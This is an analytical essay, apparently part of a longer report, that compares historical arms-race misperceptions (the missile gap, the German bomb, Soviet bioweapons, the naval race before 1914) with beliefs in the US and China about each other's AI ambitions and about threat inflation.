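In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon be far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

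American intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet ICBM force was growing but disagreed about how fast. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the agencies' 1960 forecasts. For mid-1961, the CIA had expected 150 Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, the CIA had expected 400, the Army and Navy 200, and the Air Force 700. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, gave the highest number for both dates.

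The analysts had little evidence. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In April 1960 a working group of intelligence officers reported that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, which contradicted the official estimate. That August the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, and over the following year the photographs settled most of the argument.

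The agencies issued a secret correction on 21 September 1961. According to the declassified text, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. By that count, the CIA's forecast had been six to fifteen times too high. Historians with access to Russian sources put the number even lower, at about half a dozen or fewer. The agencies now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe.

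The other agencies cut their forecast for mid-1963 to between 75 and 125 ICBM launchers. The Air Force dissented and kept to higher estimates of about 50 in 1961 and 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies were right. A later estimate released by the State Department put the number at 105 to 120 on 1 October 1963.

The American build-up continued even after accurate information became available. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines, a force many times larger than the one that had caused the scare.

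In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs and he had no evidence that it planned to build a great many. But it had the factories to do so, and the United States built its own missiles in case it did. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. McNamara was defending his own record, and he left out the pressure from Congress and from Air Force commanders who wanted even more missiles. Still, his explanation fits the 1961 estimate, whose analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963.

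The satellites corrected an error about Soviet capabilities and left calibrated uncertainty about Soviet intentions. Missiles took years to build, so McNamara had to base his decisions on what the Soviet Union might have in 1966, which no photograph could show. The analysts also turned out to be right about what Soviet leaders wanted, since the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs by the end of the decade. It is much harder to say whether it would have built so many without the American example.

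The correction that reassured Washington also made Moscow's position worse. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead, which ended the Soviet bluff. A year later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was secretly putting missiles in Cuba. In his 2001 article on the Cold War, Jervis cited research indicating that Khrushchev wanted them partly for protection against an American first strike, so that he could press the West over Berlin.

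How much the false estimates contributed to the scare is debatable. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that they added to it but did not cause it, and attributes it to the shock of the Soviet advances in 1957. The CIA had an obvious interest in saying so, but if this account is right, more careful analysis would have calmed the public only a little.

### The German atomic bomb

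The Allied atomic project began with a reasonable fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. A wartime American report, now held by the National Security Archive, warned that Germany might be ahead and might produce bombs sooner. German companies had also been buying a lot of uranium. *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton's 2013 dissertation on American atomic intelligence, reports that when American investigators reached the offices of a Belgian mining firm in September 1944, they learned that it had shipped more than 1,000 tons to Germany during the occupation.

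There was hardly a race between the United States and Germany to build an atomic bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme. It had a research project on nuclear energy that cost about 10 million marks. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, about 500 times as much at the 1940 exchange rate, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. Popp and his colleagues think that a German uranium bomb was out of reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if a determined effort had begun by about mid-1940. The early fear of a German bomb was therefore a fear of something that could have happened.

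Historians still argue about why the German project didn't produce a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, which Popp and colleagues deny. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, gives several reasons. One that matters for theories of arms races is that the Germans did not fear an Allied bomb the way the Allies feared a German one. German intelligence seems to have had no idea how large the American project was. If both governments had been well informed, the Americans might have relaxed and the Germans might have started to hurry.

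The Allies could perhaps have learned earlier that Germany would not get a bomb. According to an article from the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists knew this by the summer of 1943, but the Americans did not accept what little they were told. The article also claims that German physicists deliberately played down the bomb's prospects, which most historians reject, so it is not a very reliable source.

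The convincing evidence came from the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German atomic research. On 25 November 1944 it entered Strasbourg, where German physicists had been working at the university. The next day its commander, Boris Pash, found several of them in a hospital, disguised as medical staff. They revealed nothing under questioning, but their letters and papers showed that in August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor and had separated no useful amount of the uranium isotope needed for a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

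Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, was persuaded at once that there would be no German bomb. He told Eisenhower's chief of staff that the army could therefore take another two years to win the war if it had to. Some doubt remained in December 1944, when Moe Berg, an American agent, took a pistol to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb, but he decided that it wasn't. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was more guarded than Bush, and wrote in March 1945 that the papers tended to confirm that Germany was behind.

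Work at the American plants did not slow down. At Hanford, in Washington State, the second of three large plutonium reactors started up in December 1944 and the third in February 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the bomb project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. Once it was clear that Hitler wouldn't have one, Rotblat asked to go home to Britain, and he sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. The CERN Courier notes that few others at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned whether to continue.

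Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and let others decide how to use their work. He was writing about 40 years later, as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, but his list is believable because none of the reasons has much to do with Germany.

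Governments had found other purposes for the bomb before the Allies reached Strasbourg. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), the American and British leaders agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan and that their countries would go on developing atomic energy together after Japan's defeat. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) gives two purposes, winning the war sooner and making the United States safer in future by keeping its lead. Rotblat remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Time's *Historical Notes* reports Groves's later claim that on 30 December 1944, with the Allied offensive stalled, Roosevelt was also willing to drop the bomb on Germany.

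The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein describing a gradual change of goal, from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for striking first. The Alsos Mission's goal changed similarly. Goudsmit had told his wife he might be home by Christmas, but in January 1945 the mission got more staff and equipment of its own. Houghton argues that its main task was now to keep German uranium, laboratories and scientists out of Soviet hands.

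The Allies judged Hitler's aims correctly but were mistaken about what Germany was building. They had good reasons for that mistaken belief, and they started the project because of it. By the time they corrected it, the factories were running and the project no longer depended on it. Correcting it earlier, say in 1942, would have had a much better chance of changing the decision.

### Biological weapons after 1969

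When the United States publicly gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union didn't believe it. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, which was done by 1973. The United States kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In April 1972 it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. The convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspection system.

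The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. In their standard history of the programme, published in 2012, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that it employed tens of thousands of people and tried to engineer more dangerous germs.

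Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Alibek joined Biopreparat only in 1975, so he can report what its staff believed but not why the leadership acted as it did a few years earlier.

Soviet officials had some grounds for suspicion. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was fairly weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because a country with thousands of nuclear weapons had little need of biological ones. The research that continued also looked suspicious. The army still did defensive work at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where it had previously developed weapons, and scientists have to grow anthrax to develop a vaccine against it. Any large drug company also had equipment that could produce germs in bulk. Soviet officials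 were hiding their own weapons programme inside a pharmaceutical industry, so they could easily imagine the Americans doing the same.

During the Cold War, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed false reports to Soviet military intelligence, including some about chemical weapons that didn't work. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, argued in 2000 that one such operation had led the Soviets to believe in a secret American biological programme at about the time the real one was ending. If so, the Soviets held this false belief partly because Americans had planted evidence for it, not simply because they had misread the evidence.

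Suspicion can't be the whole explanation. The Soviet programme dated back to the 1920s, and around 1970 ambitious scientists were telling the military that new genetic methods would produce far better weapons. Both groups gained money and influence from the expansion. A treaty that disarmed the other side and allowed no inspections gave a greedy actor an opportunity, as well as giving a frightened one reason to worry. Russia's military archives on the programme remain closed, so nobody can say how much each motive mattered.

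In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected a violation, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States had been too trusting, but discovering this did not start a race, because it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence and did not go back to making biological ones.

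The Soviet side got its best look at the American programme in December 1991, when a delegation that included Alibek visited Fort Detrick and three other sites. Alibek wrote that the visit convinced him the Americans had no weapons programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Correcting the Soviet misreading may have contributed to that decision, but so may the collapse of the Soviet Union in the same month as the visit and the lack of money. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US government has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme. If that is true, seeing for themselves that the Americans had stopped was not enough to make the Russians stop.

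### Was the Anglo-German naval race a spiral?

Historians disagree about whether the naval race before 1914, the textbook example of a spiral, really was one. The case for real German ambition rests mainly on German documents. In a memorandum of June 1897, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz named Britain as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy and called for a battle fleet to use as political leverage against it. The navy laws of 1898 and 1900 put his plan into effect, and the second provided for 38 battleships. In 1961 the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had sought world power and had been ready to go to war for it. If Fischer was right, the British leaders who were alarmed had read Germany's intentions correctly.

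Other historians spread the responsibility more widely. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) portrays the leaders of 1914 as alike in their fears and carelessness, with no single culprit. Germans could also say they only wanted what Britain already had, a navy able to protect its trade and colonies.

In the naval scare of 1909, the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day, and Parliament eventually paid for eight new ones. Winston Churchill, who as a minister had argued for four, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts and that Britain's margin in 1912 was ample. Much like the missile gap, this was an error about capabilities, but the British had understood the political purpose of the rivalry fairly well.

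The attempt to end the race shows how much of it came from conflicting aims. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss limits on both fleets. In return, the Germans wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused because this would have left France to face Germany without British help. Each side understood what the other was asking for. The naval race eased over the next two years, but mainly because Germany needed the money for its army.

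Ambition and fear were hard to separate even in German minds. Jervis pointed out that many Germans believed their country had to choose between world power and decline. Leaders who think this way may want only safety, yet no reasonable concession can reassure them. The naval race looks more like a response to a real German challenge than a spiral of mutual error, though British exaggeration added to it in 1909. The July crisis that led to the war is a separate question, and historians agree less about it.

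### What Jervis concluded about the Cold War

By 2001 Jervis could draw on a decade of research in newly opened Soviet archives. He concluded that the Cold War had elements of a security dilemma but was rooted in a clash between two social systems. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his astonishment that the scholar best known for the security dilemma did not think it explained the Cold War, its most famous example.

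His main evidence was about what Soviet leaders wanted. The archives had revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. But Soviet leaders believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so they could not accept the world as it was. At Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that nobody could stop an idea from spreading, and that conflict was inevitable if the United States tried to keep communism within its existing borders. Kennedy understood this position well enough. Josef Stalin had been even harder to reassure, because he saw rivals as mortal threats and needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home.

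The situation at the end of the Second World War suited American leaders, and they would have frozen it if they had believed that was possible. Instead, they tried to weaken the Soviet Union wherever they could, and to Soviet leaders this looked just like expansion. Jervis called this a deep security dilemma, one that better understanding alone could not have resolved.

He also found mistakes that fit the deterrence model. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Western leaders took the attack as proof that he would run high risks to expand. Both sides were wrong, and clearer American resolve might have prevented the war.

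Jervis thought the spiral model best explained the arms race itself, especially after the mid-1960s, when both sides could retaliate for a nuclear attack. Both mostly feared falling behind, but each believed the other wanted superiority for political leverage. In Europe, the Soviet Union kept a large army arranged for attack, though its leaders did not seriously contemplate an unprovoked invasion after 1950. The West responded with more nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. The Soviet Union could have reassured the West much earlier by adopting a defensive posture, but few civilian leaders in Moscow knew much about military plans, and Leonid Brezhnev did not want to challenge the generals. Both sides could also have accepted the division of Europe by the early 1950s, yet they took almost 25 years to formalise it.

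How much misperception mattered therefore depends on what one is trying to explain. Accurate beliefs about intentions might have prevented a good part of the arms race of the 1960s and 1970s, but they would not have ended the rivalry. Jervis admitted that even complete records might not show how Soviet leaders would have responded to a friendlier American policy. He also noted that the Cold War ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the idea of world politics as a class struggle, a change in Soviet aims that came before the change in American beliefs.

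### Counting weapons and judging potential

Governments corrected their errors about capabilities most easily when they could count the weapons. An ICBM launcher in 1961 was a large object in a fixed place, and a dreadnought took years to build in a public shipyard. Intentions were much harder to check. The Soviet visitors to Fort Detrick in 1991 could inspect the buildings, but some remained suspicious afterward.

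Houghton notes that military intelligence can count tanks, but scientific intelligence has to judge what a country's researchers might achieve. The American government overestimated German physicists and then underestimated Soviet ones. The consensus was that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Accurate information about the test made the United States race harder. Four months after announcing the test, President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

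AI is harder to observe than missile launchers but easier to observe than laboratory research. Satellites can see large data centres, and analysts can estimate how many chips a country has bought. But a new training method can't be photographed, and a copied model can fit on a few disks. Governments would therefore probably take longer to correct their mistakes about AI than they did in the missile gap, when photographs settled the numbers within about a year. The search for the German bomb is a closer comparison, and the evidence there came from private letters that an army had to capture.

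## What the United States and China want from AI, and what each thinks the other wants

Because the American and Chinese governments keep their files on AI closed, evidence about what they want from it has to come from public plans, budgets, speeches, and the rules each government imposes on the other's companies. Officials write plans and speeches partly to influence their audiences, so what a government pays for or forbids is usually better evidence than what it announces.

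### American beliefs about China

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this in *Against racing to AGI* as an example of growing enthusiasm for a race, though they doubted that one had begun. The original Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The comparison therefore also points to the risk of overestimating a rival, which the commission probably did not intend.

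The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the next month, several of its officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance, according to Transformer. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes how a general worry about AI misuse became a worry about China in particular. American policy then aimed both to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down.

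The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed its meaning. It put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and declared in the first line that the United States was competing for "global dominance" in AI. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology, which makes the contest a race for customers. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* likens this kind of race to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons.

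President Trump repeated the theme in September 2026. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump said he worried about losing America's edge over China and that winning would help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 26 September, just after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said there would be no brakes on AI. He also said he would rather not "integrate" with China because the United States was "leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

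Three days later he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name makes American intentions harder to read, because a Chinese analyst who finds it in an American document can't tell whether officials mean ordinary chatbots or a system far beyond human ability. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have taken the change as a threat. Its foreign ministry said it attached importance to the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

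Trump spoke mostly about the value of winning ("Whoever wins AI wins") and about who is ahead ("leading by a lot"). These are beliefs about the technology and about capabilities. Neither depends on what China wants, so correcting his view of Chinese intentions might not change his policy. If he values the lead for its own sake and learned that China isn't racing, he would conclude only that the lead is easier to keep. Other Americans do rely on a belief about China's intentions. For example, the review commission's programme makes much more sense if China is trying to reach AGI first.

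### The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued this case most persistently. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone who describes AI as a race for global dominance is in the West. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that it was unclear whether they saw it as desirable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude more cautiously that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence.

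China's national plans focus mostly on using AI across the economy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. But China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to the publication Transformer. The initiative aims to spread AI through factories, services and other industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for AGI, which falls far short of a crash programme. The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

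Spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that says it wants AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

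Many Chinese experts also doubt that today's methods will lead there. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that in 2025 most of the government's influential advisers saw those methods as promising but probably inadequate. AI has advanced so much since then that some may have changed their minds. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Scepticism about AI's economic benefits persists too. In the autumn of 2026, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that AI had raised productivity little outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

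Rendall and colleagues also see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and a government that hoped to reach superintelligence alone would have good reason to stop them. But publishing also helps companies that are behind win users, so it is consistent with a country trying to catch up as well as with one that isn't racing. China's work on AI safety is also ambiguous. In February 2025 Chinese researchers, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. This suggests real concern about the risks, but it was a small commitment that a racing government could also have made.

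The main weakness in this case is that it can't separate what China wants from what its chips and money allow. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' modest spending partly to American chip controls and partly to a shortage of capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If scarcity is holding China back, it might start racing as soon as it had enough chips. An American official could therefore accept every fact Ó hÉigeartaigh cites and still want to keep the controls.

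### Evidence of Chinese ambition

Xi told senior officials at a study session in October 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a path to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report about Chinese talk of superintelligence and the attention it was getting in the United States.

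*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites two other signs in its notes: a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI, and official advice to Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The investment is more than twice what Alibaba plans to spend, but it is for the AI industry in general, not for AGI. The travel advice suggests that the government thinks its AI experts know things worth protecting, though it may only fear that American authorities would detain them.

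China is also trying hard to make its own chips. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for this, according to *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024). Werner presents the fund as a response to American restrictions, but it was the third such fund in a decade, and China set up the first two before the controls of October 2022. China already wanted self-reliance, though the controls may have made it more urgent.

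The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. His view is compatible with much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence, because people use "race" for several different things. The public record strongly supports the claim that China wants to be a leading AI power, and it shows that some Chinese companies want AGI. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to get AGI before the United States, and no direct evidence that it plans to use AGI to dominate other countries.

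China could still have a secret state AI project. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers, but that programme didn't need hundreds of thousands of scarce chips or new power stations to run them. A Chinese project that did would be harder to hide, so the lack of any sign of one is fairly good evidence that it doesn't exist. A smaller programme to find better training methods would be much harder to rule out.

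American officials who say that China is a serious competitor are right, but those who cite a Chinese AGI crash programme to justify an American one go beyond the evidence. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, similarly accepts that the competition and the risks are real, but thinks that a strategy of moving as fast as possible and denying China as many chips as possible rests on an incomplete diagnosis.

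### How Chinese observers read the United States

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success caused two kinds of alarm in China, one about falling behind in technology and strategic competition and the other about ideology and regime security. The government responded by regulating generative AI at home while pushing Chinese developers to improve. DeepSeek's success then caused new alarm in the United States, and the competition intensified.

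Only part of this fits the spiral model. The fear of falling behind could come from misreading American intentions, but the fear for the regime doesn't depend on the United States being hostile. A chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects freely is a problem for the Communist Party even if its engineers never considered China.

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies the security dilemma directly in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). Xiao writes that China's rise, its industrial policy "Made in China 2025" and its overseas infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, made American policymakers afraid of losing global leadership. They responded with export controls, tighter screening of foreign investment, and restrictions on particular Chinese companies. Chinese observers see these measures as an attempt to contain China's AI, preserve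 American hegemony and deny China its right to technological progress. Xiao is unusual in explaining both sides' fears, but treats China's own actions as ordinary development that others found alarming.

The Chinese press was blunter in September 2026. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposals, which included a slowdown and continued restrictions on chip sales to China, a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and China has accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. In another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quotes Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University. Xin thinks American officials are afraid that China will catch up if they slow down or regulate, whereas the newspaper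 attributes a plan for dominance to them. A state newspaper chooses its experts and its words to suit the government, so none of this shows what Chinese leaders believe in private.

Much of the Chinese reading of American aims is correct. The Biden administration set out to slow China's AI, Amodei recommended continuing to do so, and Trump said he wanted to keep the lead. American officials and executives have argued about these aims in public, as Kydd would expect of a democracy, so Beijing did not have to infer them. On the public evidence, Chinese commentators seem to misread American aims less than American advocates of an AGI race misread Chinese ones.

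It is harder for Chinese analysts to know why the United States wants the lead. An American government that wanted permanent dominance would restrict chip sales, but so would one that only feared being dominated. An analyst might think the two motives equally likely, and expect a government seeking dominance to always impose controls and a fearful one to do so 90 percent of the time. Seeing the controls should then raise the analyst's estimate that the United States seeks dominance only from 50 to 53 percent. Treating the controls as proof of a wish for hegemony goes well beyond the evidence.

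Chinese readers can also go wrong by treating American statements as parts of one plan. Amodei wanted to slow AI down and keep China behind, and Trump rejected the slowdown within a day. Sacks preferred that China depend on American chips rather than do without them. The Biden officials who designed the first controls expected AGI soon, but some of their successors don't. Combining the most alarming statement from each would produce a strategy that none of them holds.

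Still, better information about American motives might not reassure Beijing much, because the export controls deprive Chinese companies of the same chips whether Washington imposed them out of ambition or fear.

### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more urgent than the evidence shows, usually to win support for a policy. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some Americans are doing this with China. They compare the AI industry with groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats. The US Air Force, which gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, had much the same incentive.

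The possible gains are large. Transformer's article, which draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives several examples:

- **Public money.** In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
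- **Military contracts.** The software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI both warned of China's progress and urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI. In the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.
- **Lighter regulation.** In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI invoked China in every proposal it sent to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan, including one to relax copyright rules.
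- **Investment returns.** Shortly after publishing his essays on the need to beat China, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

None of this proves that the warnings are false or insincere. Werner thinks investors and military suppliers are probably motivated by profit, but finds in the early writings of Altman and Amodei a deep conviction that AI is a winner-takes-all contest. People who doubt the race have interests too. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, so it benefits when Washington worries less. The Chinese government benefits if Americans decide that it isn't racing and relax the controls.

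A better test is which policies people use the argument to support. Anthropic has used the race with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia and Sacks have used it to argue for looser ones. Other companies have used it to argue against safety rules, state laws and copyright. If people draw opposite conclusions from the same threat, and each conclusion suits the person who draws it, the threat probably didn't decide their positions. Anthropic is a partial exception, since Amodei has also used the danger of AI to argue for slowing his own industry.

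Evidence affects honest errors and claims made for advantage differently. An official who wrongly believes that China has a secret AGI project may change policy on learning that it doesn't, while a lobbyist who wants a contract will look for another argument. What the lobbyist contributes to the race comes from a conflict of interest, so it doesn't count toward the misperception component. But if a senator believes the lobbyist when better evidence was available, the senator's mistake does count.

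Chinese officials have their own reasons to sound peaceful, so talking to them is not enough to correct the senator. That also requires people who can study Chinese plans and spending and have no stake in the conclusion. Such people may be hard to find. For example, Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that helped shape Biden's AI policy.

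### Whether the narrative is making itself true

Werner warned in 2024 that talk of a race could cause one. American companies want to persuade American officials that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, but Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders believe it, they have to catch up or stop the United States from becoming dominant, perhaps by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Either response would convince Americans that they were right to be afraid. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which each American restriction leads China to look for new leverage.

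Some of this has happened. After the first chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and put more money into its own chip industry. But China was responding to the controls, and might have done the same if no American had ever mentioned a race. There is little evidence about the effect of the talk itself. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan appeared. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there had complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

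The Chinese government has not announced anything like a national AGI project, though Americans have warned for years that it already had one. Chinese interest in AGI and superintelligence has grown since 2025, but so has everyone's, because the technology has improved so quickly. To tell whether Chinese leaders are also reacting to what they think the United States intends, an observer would need to know what they have said to each other about it. On present evidence, American policy has probably strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, but it has not produced a Chinese race to superintelligence.

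If a mistaken American belief that China was racing for AGI led China to race, the misperception would become hard to find. Suppose the true chance that China would race is 20 percent, but American officials believe it is 60 percent and race in response. China becomes alarmed, and the true chance rises to 60 percent. The American estimate is now accurate, so the misperception component has fallen to zero, even though an error started the race. This is a reason to correct mistaken beliefs early.

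### Conflicts that accurate beliefs would leave

Taiwan is the most dangerous source of conflict between the two countries. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island as part of China. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. American leaders know that Beijing wants control of the island, and Chinese leaders know that the United States arms it and opposes Chinese control of it. More accurate beliefs could still ease narrower fears, for instance if China wrongly expected the United States to help Taiwan declare independence.

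The two armed forces also have incompatible goals. The United States wants to be able to fight in the western Pacific, and China wants to be able to keep it out. If AI helps one side find ships or aim missiles, the other becomes less safe, whatever either side intends. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Chinese planners would have to respond to the resulting weapons even if they were sure the United States would never attack first.

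The economic conflict is milder, because both countries can become richer from AI. But they can't both set the world's standards or supply most of its customers, and each side understands this contest well enough. American companies sell access to the most capable models, and Chinese companies offer cheaper ones that anyone can download and adapt. ABC News reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants more open American models to counter the Chinese ones. The United States has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems.

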